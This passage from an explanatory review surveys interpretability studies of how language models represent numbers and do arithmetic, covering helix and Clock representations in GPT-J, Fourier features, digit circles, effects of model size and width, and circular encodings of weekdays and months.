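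| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Combined | Sums that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | numbers near 95 |

As in Haiku's circuit, there is no separate carrying step, because the circle with period 100 represents the last two digits together. The line only has to separate 95 from 195, so it can be quite inaccurate.

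To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one addition and replaced the activity at the first number with the helix for a different number. They then measured how far the score of the new correct answer rose, and compared the helix with other ways of describing the same activity:

| What they inserted | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The real activity for the new number | 8.34 |
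| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix retained 86% of the full effect. It beat the same number of principal components, which is a demanding comparison because those are the directions in which the activity varies most. The helix also worked for numbers that the researchers left out of the fit. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the effect disappeared. Removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing everything at that position.

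But the helix does not fully describe numbers. It also did better than the principal components on subtracting 23, but worse on integer division by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$.

A model might use circles because adding along a line works only if the line is very exact. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. A rough calculation shows why the line is so inaccurate. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so if 0.3% of their variance is unexplained, the typical error is about 1.6 for one number and about 2.2 for the sum of two. The sum has to be within 0.5 of the right answer, which would happen about 18% of the time. On the circle with period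 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so a small error in the angle doesn't change the digit.

### From operands to answer in GPT-J

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, GPT-J, whose 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27, adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices into a helix for the sum. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the score of the answer.

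Patching experiments support this division. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduces the effect of the last position's activity better than 27 principal components do. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 fit the helix of the sum increasingly well and affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19, the fit gets worse and the effect on the answer becomes more direct. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' total effect. Eleven deliver the two numbers, five late ones send the sum to the output, and four do both.

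The account also extends to single neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in total, are enough to solve 80% of the problems that the full model solves. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these neurons as a sum of straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$:

$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\ b,\ a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t+\sum_{T}c_{T,t}\cos\frac{2\pi\,(t-d_{T,t})}{T}\right]$$

Here $c$ sets the strength of each term and $d$ sets the position of its peak. With these fitted inputs in place of the real ones, the model performed about 75% as well.

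The method also helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. With a short instruction before each problem, the model gets 80.5% of two-digit additions right. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly ten too low and 27.9% are exactly ten too high. The researchers attribute these errors to the last step. GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers ten away from the right answer also score highly. The scores also tend to slope down towards larger numbers, which favours answers that are too low. The researchers found no sign that the model was failing to carry, since the answers that were ten too low were not concentrated in sums whose last digits add up to ten or more. An imprecise size estimate in 18L would also produce errors of exactly ten.

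### Waves and digits in other models

Earlier evidence for waves came from a model with extra training in addition. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, until it got 99.7% of test sums right. They then filtered slow waves (long periods) or fast waves (short periods) out of different parts of the model and measured its accuracy again:

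| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, GPT-2-XL made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. So GPT-2-XL, like Haiku, has both the sum's rough size and its exact last digit. Attention may not handle the last digit in every model, since in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the combining of the two numbers.

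The waves come from ordinary pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it developed no such waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and often missed the answer by one. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, about a twelfth as many, reached just 54% when trained the same way. But when the researchers gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept those fixed, it got every test sum right in all five runs, outperforming the GPT-2-XL trained from random weights.

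*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) found circles for individual digits. Levy and Geva trained probes to place each digit of a number on its own circle, then tested them on new numbers. The probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The rates were 67% and 72% in base 5, and 16% or less in every other base. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle almost never recovered it. Both models had digit circles, though only Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, so the circles don't depend on seeing separate digits.

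The models make some use of these circles. In Llama, Levy and Geva turned one digit's circle by half a turn while the model was completing a prompt such as "375+0=". Turning the tens digit's circle should change the answer from 375 to 325. Depending on the digit, they got exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random number would match about 0.1% of the time. Most attempts missed the exact number, so either Llama has other information about the number too, or the researchers intervened after some of the information had already passed to other parts of the model.

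A circle for the tens digit differs slightly from a circle with period 100. On the digit circle, 30 and 39 are in the same place, and 40 is 36 degrees further on. On the circle with period 100, 39 is 32.4 degrees from 30 and only 3.6 degrees from 40. To add 36 and 59 with separate digits, the model needs to carry to get from 3 and 5 to the 9 in the tens place, but with period 100 it doesn't need to carry.

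One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's checks supports the smooth circle in GPT-J. They fitted a helix with period 100 to numbers that don't end in 3, and 93 landed between 89 and 95, roughly where it should be. Levy and Geva studied other models, so both results could be right.

### How a wave becomes a rule

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured neurons at different stages. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled a neuron's input before the activation function, while Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity afterwards. An activation function that cuts off low values can turn a smooth wave into a pattern that looks like a rule.

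Take a neuron whose input is a wave of period 10 with its peak at sums ending in 5. The input is 1 at the peak, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and 0.31 for sums ending in 3 or 7. Suppose the neuron subtracts a threshold and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. The precision score proposed for comparing 18L with Haiku is the share of the neuron's activity that falls on sums ending in 5:

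| Input | Threshold (share of the peak) | Precision for "ends in 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 0 | 31% |
| Period 10 | 50% | 45% |
| Period 10 | 85% | 100% |
| Periods 2, 5 and 10, equally strong | 0 | 57% |
| Periods 2, 5 and 10, equally strong | 20% | 100% |

All five versions are most active on sums ending in 5, so an automatic test based on ranking would give them the same label. A helix can support a blurry rule or a sharp one, depending on the threshold and how many waves the neuron combines. If larger models have more precise neurons, the cause could be a different threshold or a different number of waves, with the same underlying method.

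A thresholded wave with a long period can act as a range rule. With a period of 100 and a threshold at 59% of the wave's maximum height, a neuron is active on sums within about 15 of the peak. It would also be active on sums 100 higher, so it needs the line to tell the two ranges apart.

The four neurons that Nikankin and colleagues show for addition in Llama3-8B also fit the order of steps in GPT-J. The two in layers 16 and 17 respond to the input numbers, and the two in layer 31 respond to the result. Four neurons are too few to establish that this order is typical. A stronger test would be to rotate the circle for the last digit of the sum at a layer halfway through the model. If the later neurons read from a shared helix, all those that track the last digit should change together.

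### What the helix can't describe

Some rules don't fit the helix at all. Adding 100 to a number leaves its position on all four circles unchanged and moves it a fixed distance along the line. So for any unit that adds up these terms, every extra 100 changes its input by the same amount:

$$f(s+100)-f(s)=100\,c$$

Haiku has features that promote any number starting with 9, or with 95. The same circles and line can't describe how these features promote answers, because a feature's support would have to fall with each extra 100 to favour 95 over 195, but rise to favour 955 over 855. These features need some other description of numbers, presumably one related to how people write them. Haiku's feature for "simple" numbers also fits the circles and line poorly.

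A similar problem arises for the Llama3-8B neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Under the helix formula, its input at 165 would be halfway between its inputs at 65 and 265. If its input exceeds the threshold at 165, it must also exceed it at 65 or 265, which are both outside the neuron's range. The formula therefore doesn't cover the wider range of numbers in the other study. This doesn't contradict Kantamneni and Tegmark's measurements, because they fitted the helix only to numbers from 0 to 99 and found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

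For addition, the waves seem to account for the modulo rules, since the only remainders Arora and colleagues found Llama's neurons tracking depend on the last digit. But for multiplication, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that responds to multiples of 13, a period the helix doesn't have.

### How the sum gets onto the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that GPT-J represents each operand as a helix and later represents the sum as a helix too. They suspect that it gets from the operand helices to the sum helix using the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the necessary multiplication in the model.

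A lookup table could produce the same helix. If a feature for "one number ends in 6, the other in 9" wrote the position of 5 onto the circle with period 10, the residual stream would contain the helix of the sum without the model adding any angles, and every test of the later layers would give the same result. Haiku does combine its operands with features of this kind. So while there is good evidence that GPT-J represents sums on a helix, there is much less evidence that it adds by rotating a helix.

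Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, suggest that Llama-7B, an older model, adds using memorised one-digit sums. Disabling one of its 1,024 attention heads lowered accuracy on two-digit additions from 96.8% to 42.9%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount on one-digit and three-digit additions, so they hypothesise that the head stores the one-digit sums that all of these need. But disabling a head that only delivered one of the numbers to the last position would also lower accuracy by a similar amount at every length, and the most important heads in Llama3-8B do deliver numbers.

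The Clock account fits the most accurate of the three models tested least well. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave each model the same 10,000 additions, with a short instruction suited to that model. Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Llama also represents its input numbers on a helix, but the helix for the sum affects its answers less than in the other two models. The researchers conclude that Llama probably uses modified algorithms, and suggest that its gated MLPs are the cause.

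A neuron in a simple MLP, like GPT-J's, uses a single weighted sum of the residual stream. In a gated MLP, it takes two, passes one of them through the activation function and multiplies the results:

$$\text{activity} = \sigma(g)\times u$$

Multiplication lets one neuron pick out a range of results, which otherwise takes two steps. For example, let $g$ be the result minus 150, let $u$ be 180 minus the result, and let $\sigma$ replace negative values with zero. The neuron's activity is then positive only for results between 150 and 180. It is negative for larger results, so the neuron would suppress the answers it usually promotes. Multiplication could be why some of Llama's neurons have patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

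But the Clock algorithm also needs multiplication, so gating should make the Clock easier to implement too. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not investigate further, and Llama differs from the two older models in its training as well as its MLPs. Training two otherwise identical models, one with gated MLPs and one without, would test their suggestion. Until someone does that, Llama's higher accuracy is not evidence that a better model uses a cleaner version of the Clock.

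### The same sum in code and in words

If heuristic neurons represent arithmetic rather than a particular way of writing it, a model should use the same ones when it solves a word problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as plain symbols, Python code and short word problems, then searched for the important neurons in each format separately.

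The sets of neurons used for each of the three notations overlap most among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer, and less important neurons are more specific to one notation. In the later layers, the neurons common to all three notations are enough to restore nearly all addition performance, and removing them hurts performance far more than removing the same number of random neurons.

A model sometimes solves a problem in one notation but fails on it in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit rather than from different circuits. This seems right for the last part of the calculation. But the shared neurons help to write the answer, so copying their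 activity would supply the right answer regardless of what went wrong earlier. The original fault could still be in a part that depends on notation, such as the attention heads that find the two numbers.

The researchers also labelled the shared neurons separately in each notation, using Nikankin and colleagues' method. For addition, the larger models' neurons kept their labels more often:

| Model | Shared neurons | With a label | Same label in all three notations | Expected by chance |
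|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 332 | 203 | 36.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 661 | 492 | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% |

In all three models, neurons keep their labels across notations well above chance, so many neurons have a stable role. Even in the largest model, though, nearly half the labels change with the notation. Some of these changes may come from the labelling, since a neuron whose fit to its rule is only slightly above the 60% cut-off can easily lose its label in another notation.

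The rise from 36% to 54% would be expected if neurons in larger models fit their rules more closely. It could also mean that the neurons respond more consistently to different wordings without being more precise. The two smaller models belong to a later release than the 8-billion-parameter model, so their training may also differ.

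## Is it size that makes the difference?

Models from one family make a fairer comparison than 18L and Haiku because they normally share a tokeniser and most of their design, and in some families they also share their training text. One experiment with OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes close to changing size alone. In that experiment, whether a model learned modular addition at all depended on its width. Learning modular addition is different from representing sums sharply, however.

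### Larger and smaller models from one family

Naganna and colleagues labelled neurons in three Llama models and also tested how well each model represents its answers. They trained a linear probe to read the answer from the residual stream at the last position, using only problems the model had solved. The problems covered all four operations and had more than 900 different answers.

| Model | First layer where the probe is right over half the time | Best probe accuracy | Shared addition neurons that fit a rule |
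|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 73.3% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 | 89.1% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 19 | 92.4% | 76% |

The probe can read the answer more easily in the larger models, although all three solved the problems in question. This is fairly close to a measure of precision for the answer as a whole. But a larger model also has a longer vector, which gives the probe more numbers to use even if nothing in the vector is sharper. And most of the improvement comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

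The last column counts neurons that matter in symbols, code and word problems alike. The share of these neurons that fits a rule rises with size for addition, but not for the other operations. Across the three models, it is 95%, 92% and 95% for subtraction, and 63%, 50% and 55% for division. For multiplication it is 100% in all three. If size sharpened arithmetic neurons in general, one would expect more of a trend.

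The mix of rules also changes. In the smallest model, 56% of the labels for addition in plain symbols concern the result rather than the operands, compared with 76% and 79% in the other two. Depth may explain this, because the 1B model has only two layers left once the probe can read the answer, while the 8B model has 13 and so has many more neurons that could respond to a result.

Notation can matter as much as size. The 1B model gets 21% of multiplications right in plain symbols and 73% in Python code. The 3B model gets 65% right in symbols, so it would look worse than the 1B model if the 3B were tested in symbols and the 1B in Python. The prefix "calc:" raised the same concern about 18L.

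The results for Qwen3, a family from Alibaba, suggest that larger models mainly get better at less familiar notations. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, gave three Qwen3 models short calculations such as 2\*1+3, in digits and in words:

| Model | Correct in digits | Correct in words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 45.4% |
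| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.8% | 77.2% |

Only the version in words improves from 4 to 8 billion parameters. Kisako and colleagues also compared the circuits for ten arithmetic and language tasks in these models and two others. In both 8-billion-parameter models, the circuits for calculating in digits and in words resemble each other and differ from those for grammar. The tasks group in fairly similar ways across all five models, so there is no evidence here that the larger Qwen models organise arithmetic in a new way.

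*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey, covering 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons that contribute most to the model's answer. The median model was right on 87.4% of problems in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

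On average, about a quarter of the top neurons for English are also top neurons for digits. The share is about one in seven or eight for Spanish and Italian, and would be one in a hundred by chance. Models with more overlap between digits and English are also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The survey includes four sizes of Qwen-3 and three of Llama, but de Varda and colleagues don't relate overlap to size, so the correlation could come from differences between families. Each circuit is also set at 1% of the model's neurons, so larger models always have larger circuits, and we can't tell from these whether larger models need fewer neurons.

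Anthropic does link sharing to size in its comparison of languages, reporting that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. A finer transcoder probably doesn't explain the difference, because splitting features by language would reduce the overlap. Training text is a more likely explanation, since a model trained on little French or Chinese is less likely to connect words in those languages to its English features, whatever its size.

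Pythia is useful here because its developers published both its tokeniser and its training text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits for one task in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models are at least 92.9% accurate. The smallest is 30% to 67% accurate, and its circuits differ from theirs on several measures. This looks more like a minimum size for the task than circuits getting steadily crisper as models grow, though one weak model is limited evidence.

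### Attention design and the number of heads

Differences between model families can be larger than differences between sizes. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. The two families use different kinds of attention.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. The closer the match, the more the head copies of that position's value, which holds the content. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Sharing saves memory when the model runs.

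Venkatesh used three tasks, none of them arithmetic. In the first, the model has to work out who received an object in a sentence with two names. In the second, it has to continue a random sequence that it has seen earlier in the prompt. The third is recalling facts, such as capital cities. For each task, he removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance:

| Model | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts known to the whole family |
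|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh summarizes the circuits as having one or two heads under grouped-query attention and tens to hundreds under standard attention, but the counts vary more than that. Pythia needs only two to five heads for the names, and Qwen2.5 needs up to six for the repeated sequence. Pythia-160M can't do the sequence task, so its figure there means little. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, Venkatesh gives eight in one place and one in another. The count also depends heavily on which facts are tested. Pythia-6.9B needs 93 removals on the facts that all three Pythia models recall correctly, but only four on the larger set that it recalls correctly.

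Part of the difference could also come from how heads are counted. Removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, as Venkatesh points out, so one removal in Qwen2.5 can disrupt as many heads as six or seven removals in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Damage there might disrupt almost anything the model does, and Venkatesh's controls can't rule this out because they remove heads in other layers.

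He acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and that only matched models with and without grouped queries would isolate the effect. The comparison within each family is more reliable, and it shows that size alone doesn't predict how concentrated these circuits are. The Pythia counts go up and down as the models grow, and the Qwen2.5 counts barely change beyond 1.5 billion parameters.

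Venkatesh measured economy rather than precision, and for arithmetic the result bears mainly on how the numbers reach the last position. Addition seems to need fewer heads in Llama3-8B, which has grouped-query attention, than in GPT-J, which doesn't, although the two studies used different tests. But the MLPs do most of the adding, and sharing keys and values between heads doesn't change how an MLP works. A model could deliver both numbers through a single head and still add them with blurry neurons.

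### More dimensions, less interference

Superposition gives a reason to expect precision itself to improve with width. Suppose a model stores its features as random directions in a residual stream with $d$ dimensions. The squared entries of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average. Two random directions therefore overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $m$ other features are fully active at the same time, their overlaps partly cancel, and the typical error in reading one feature is

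$$\text{interference} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

The table below applies this to a feature for "the sum is 95" with 100 other features active. The feature should be 1 when the operands sum to 95 and 0 otherwise, and the model treats it as active above 0.5. The last column gives the share of active cells on the feature's operand plot that sum to 95.

| Dimensions | Typical interference | Wrong cells lit | Precision |
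|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.63 | 21% | 3% |
| 1,024 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 93% |

Going from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions only halves the interference, but it turns a nearly useless detector into a good one. Real models do better than this at small widths, because training can place features at right angles if they often occur together. Still, the example shows how width could sharpen a component without changing the method.

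The benefit disappears if the larger model also has more features active at once. Haiku's transcoder activates about 2.7 times as many features per token as 18L's. If the models themselves differ by the same ratio, Haiku would need a residual stream about 2.7 times as wide as 18L's to keep interference the same.

Random interference would light up stray cells all over an operand plot, whereas a feature that confuses 95 with 94 and 96 has a wider stripe. A helix produces wide stripes because neighbouring numbers sit close together on it, however many dimensions the model has. So if 18L's blur is mostly wide stripes, a shortage of dimensions is a poor explanation for it. Sorting the misplaced activity in both models into stray cells and near misses would help test that explanation.

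### Room for rare skills

Capacity could also matter during training, before a feature has fully formed. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models use their limited capacity for common tasks and keep losing what they learn about rare ones.

They first worked this out for simple networks that learn a mixture of tasks. Each task consists of several features, some of which matter more than others. With $\pi_k$ for how often task $k$ appears and $\lambda_{k,j}$ for the importance of its feature $j$, the value of learning that feature is

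$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

A network with room for $N$ features does best by keeping the $N$ with the highest values. Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 85% of the training data and the other 15%, and each has three features with importance 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The common task's features are worth 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's are worth 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02. The network then learns this much of each task:

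| Features the network can hold | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0% |
| 2 | 92% | 0% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% |
| 4 | 100% | 73% |
| 5 | 100% | 92% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

A network with room for two features learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the losses matched the rule. Training ten times longer did not lower the losses.

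The table also shows capacity affecting the common task. Between two and four features, the network goes from 92% to 100% of that task by adding its least important feature. Two-digit addition can't be very rare for 18L, which gets nearly all the sums right. If this account applies to 18L, the model would have the main features of addition but lack some that only refine the answer. The account connects capacity with precision, but it extrapolates from networks far simpler than 18L.

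The small networks learn something from each rare example but then lose it. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron shared by two unrelated tasks. After an example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards that task, each update from the common task multiplies the turn by $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the size of a training step. With $\eta$ at 0.01, 100 common updates leave 13% of the turn. With a second neuron, each task can have its own, and the network retains what it learned about the rare task.

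In the larger mixtures, the researchers withheld the rarest task for 1,280 steps at a time and then gave the network a concentrated batch of it, so that the task's overall share of the data stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next, while wider networks retained enough from each batch to improve with the next one.

### Five OLMo models on the same text

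To test the idea in language models, Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models of five sizes on the same text in the same order. The width of the residual stream ranged from 64 dimensions in the model they call 4M to 4,096 in the one they call 4B. All had 16 layers except the smallest, which had eight. The models also share a tokeniser and architecture, so they differ mainly in width.

They inserted two new tasks into this text. For modular addition, they chose 100 random tokens to stand for the numbers from 0 to 99. Each example consisted of two of these tokens and a third for their sum, which wrapped round at 100. They trained the model on half of the 10,000 possible sums and used the other half to test whether it had found the rule. In the other task, the model had to tell which of two tokens stood for the larger number.

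Only the larger models learned to solve sums they had not seen, and only when the task was frequent enough. At the highest frequency, every batch contained about 1,000 examples of the task, and each training sum would appear about 10,000 times over a full run of 50,000 batches.

Having too few parameters to learn addition by itself can't explain why the smallest model failed. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer network handles a slightly larger addition table with roughly 230,000 parameters, using only ten dimensions of its residual stream. The 4M OLMo model, despite its name, has nearly seven million parameters and 64 dimensions. Differences in training settings may have played a part, but the obvious difference is that the OLMo model also had to learn English. This supports the idea that tasks compete for space within a model.

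The evidence on the models' internals is less direct for precision. To see how far each model had learned the Clock method's circles, the researchers averaged the residual stream for each of the 100 answers and measured how much of the variation belongs to each frequency. They counted a frequency as present if its share was more than twice the even share:

$$P_k > 2 \times \frac{2}{p-1}$$

With $p = 100$, the threshold is about 4%. They then added up the counts over all layers, and the larger models scored higher.

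A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a crisper representation. A layer with all its variation split evenly among four frequencies would score 4, while one with its variation spread over 15 would score 15, even though each circle might account for much less of the variation. The 4M model also has only half as many layers to add up. So the count is good evidence that larger models acquire the method's components, but the share of variation in the strongest few frequencies would be a better measure of crispness.

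The comparison task gives more direct evidence about precision. In a model that has learned the task, the tokens lie in numerical order along a single line in the first layer. Swapping a token's position on this line for another's changes the model's judgement as expected 96% of the time. The researchers then measured how well a linear fit recovers the order in each model, and the fit was better in the larger ones. Noisy positions would lower that fit, so it does depend on how precisely a model represents its inputs, though not on how precisely it represents sums.

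They also looked for the interference itself by comparing gradients, the directions in which training steps change the weights. For neurons involved in the comparison task, they measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text lines up with the gradient for the task. In the 20M model, the similarity varied widely around an average of 0.10. In the 1B model, it averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. Ordinary text therefore disturbed these neurons much less in the larger model, as the theory predicts.

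### Other things that change with size

Training on more examples of a task can have the same effect as adding parameters. When Huang and colleagues kept the model at 1 billion parameters and inserted the tasks into training more often, it learned more of their features. They suggest that adding examples of a skill might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. Haiku's sharper features could therefore come from training on more arithmetic, and an operand plot couldn't distinguish this from a benefit of size. The survey by de Varda and colleagues suggests that data could have a strong effect. Models that add well in digits mostly fail when the sums are written in Italian words, presumably because their training text contains far fewer such sums.

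The length of training also matters, since networks that learn modular addition keep getting cleaner after they have memorised their examples. In OLMo, the larger models learn the task's features sooner, which explains some of the gap at any given step. But undertraining can't easily explain the whole gap, because in the longest run, of 210 billion tokens, the smallest model is trained on about 30,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 45.

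Tokenisation changes the task. A model with a token for 95 can produce the whole answer to 36+59 at once, whereas one that writes digit by digit has to start with the 9, so it must already have accounted for the carry from the last digits. de Varda and colleagues examine the neurons that produce the first token of the answer, so their circuits cover a whole number in some families and a single digit in others. This complicates comparisons between families, but models that share a tokeniser all face the same task.

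Gated MLPs may be why Llama adds more accurately than Pythia and GPT-J at a similar size, but they can't explain the differences among the three Llama models, which all have them. Fine-tuning can't explain those differences either, because Naganna and colleagues used base models. That leaves width, depth and whatever changed in pretraining between the two Llama releases. Fine-tuning could still explain the difference between Haiku and 18L.

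## How do pretrained language models do modular arithmetic?

The OLMo models learned modular addition from made-up examples that researchers inserted into their training text. Ordinary text also contains some modular arithmetic, mainly in calendars and clocks. For example, nine months after August is May. Modular arithmetic is a separate test from ordinary addition because people write numbers in base 10, which makes some remainders much easier to find than others.

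A number's last digit gives its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, but doesn't help with 7. The numbers 7, 17, 27, 37, 47, 57 and 67 all end in 7, yet they leave all seven possible remainders. For 12, the last digit only shows whether the remainder is odd or even. A model with a separate path for the last digit, such as Haiku, can add modulo 10. *Modular Arithmetic* (the title means "in modules") reports similar paths in other models, where separate groups of neurons handle units, tens and hundreds. None of these digit paths is enough for adding weekdays (modulo 7) or months (modulo 12).

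There are two obvious ways to work out 8+9 modulo 12. One uses a circle with 12 positions, 30 degrees apart, and the other uses ordinary addition followed by a correction:

| Step | Circle of 12 | Addition and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the inputs | 240° and 270° | 8 and 9 |
| Combine them | 510° | 17 |
| Remove a full cycle | 150°, the position of 5 | 17−12 = 5 |

Adding on a circle with period 12 gives the wrapped result directly, but it only works for modulus 12. Ordinary addition can be used with any modulus, but the model then needs another step to reduce the sum, for example from 17 to 5 when the modulus is 12.

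### Odd and even numbers in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the easiest modulus when they checked whether GPT-J uses its number helix for tasks other than addition. GPT-J gives the right remainder after division by 2 for 95.6% of the numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers repeated their replacement test from addition, again measuring the rise in the new correct answer's score:

| What they inserted | Rise in the score |
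|---|---|
| Circles without the line | 1.12 |
| Helix | 1.11 |
| Principal components | 1.00 |
| The real activity | 0.98 |
| Polynomial | 0.88 |

On addition, the real activity raised the score by 8.34, so all of these effects are small. The helix appears to work better than the activity it approximates, which can happen if the approximation leaves out something that works against the answer, but the difference of 0.13 could easily be noise. Each figure is an average over 100 pairs of prompts, taken at whichever layer gave the highest value. If the pairs were drawn at random, about half would also contain two odd or two even numbers, and swapping those doesn't change the answer.

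The polynomial's result is a bigger problem. A polynomial of degree nine can change direction at most eight times, too few to follow the 99 switches between odd and even from 0 to 99. Yet the polynomial still has about four fifths of the helix's effect, compared with less than half on addition. The test therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-J uses the helix's wave of period 2 here.

### Circles of days and months

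Weekdays and months are a better test because their cycles don't fit base 10. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features much as transcoders do. It found groups of features that place the days of the week or the months of the year in order around a circle.

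They then gave three models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The prompts covered every starting day with offsets of one to seven days, and every starting month with offsets of one to 12 months:

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

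To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circles, the researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position and set everything else at that token to its average. For example, moving Monday to Friday's position should change the answer for "two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Sunday. In the early layers, this intervention changed the models' scores almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

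So the model uses the circle to determine which day or month to start from. But the experiment can't show how the model then adds the offset. If the model converted Friday into a number and then added 2, moving the day on the circle would have the same effect.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the circle is seven separate states. They moved the representation round the circle in Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps, and the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved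 it by a similar amount to clock times.

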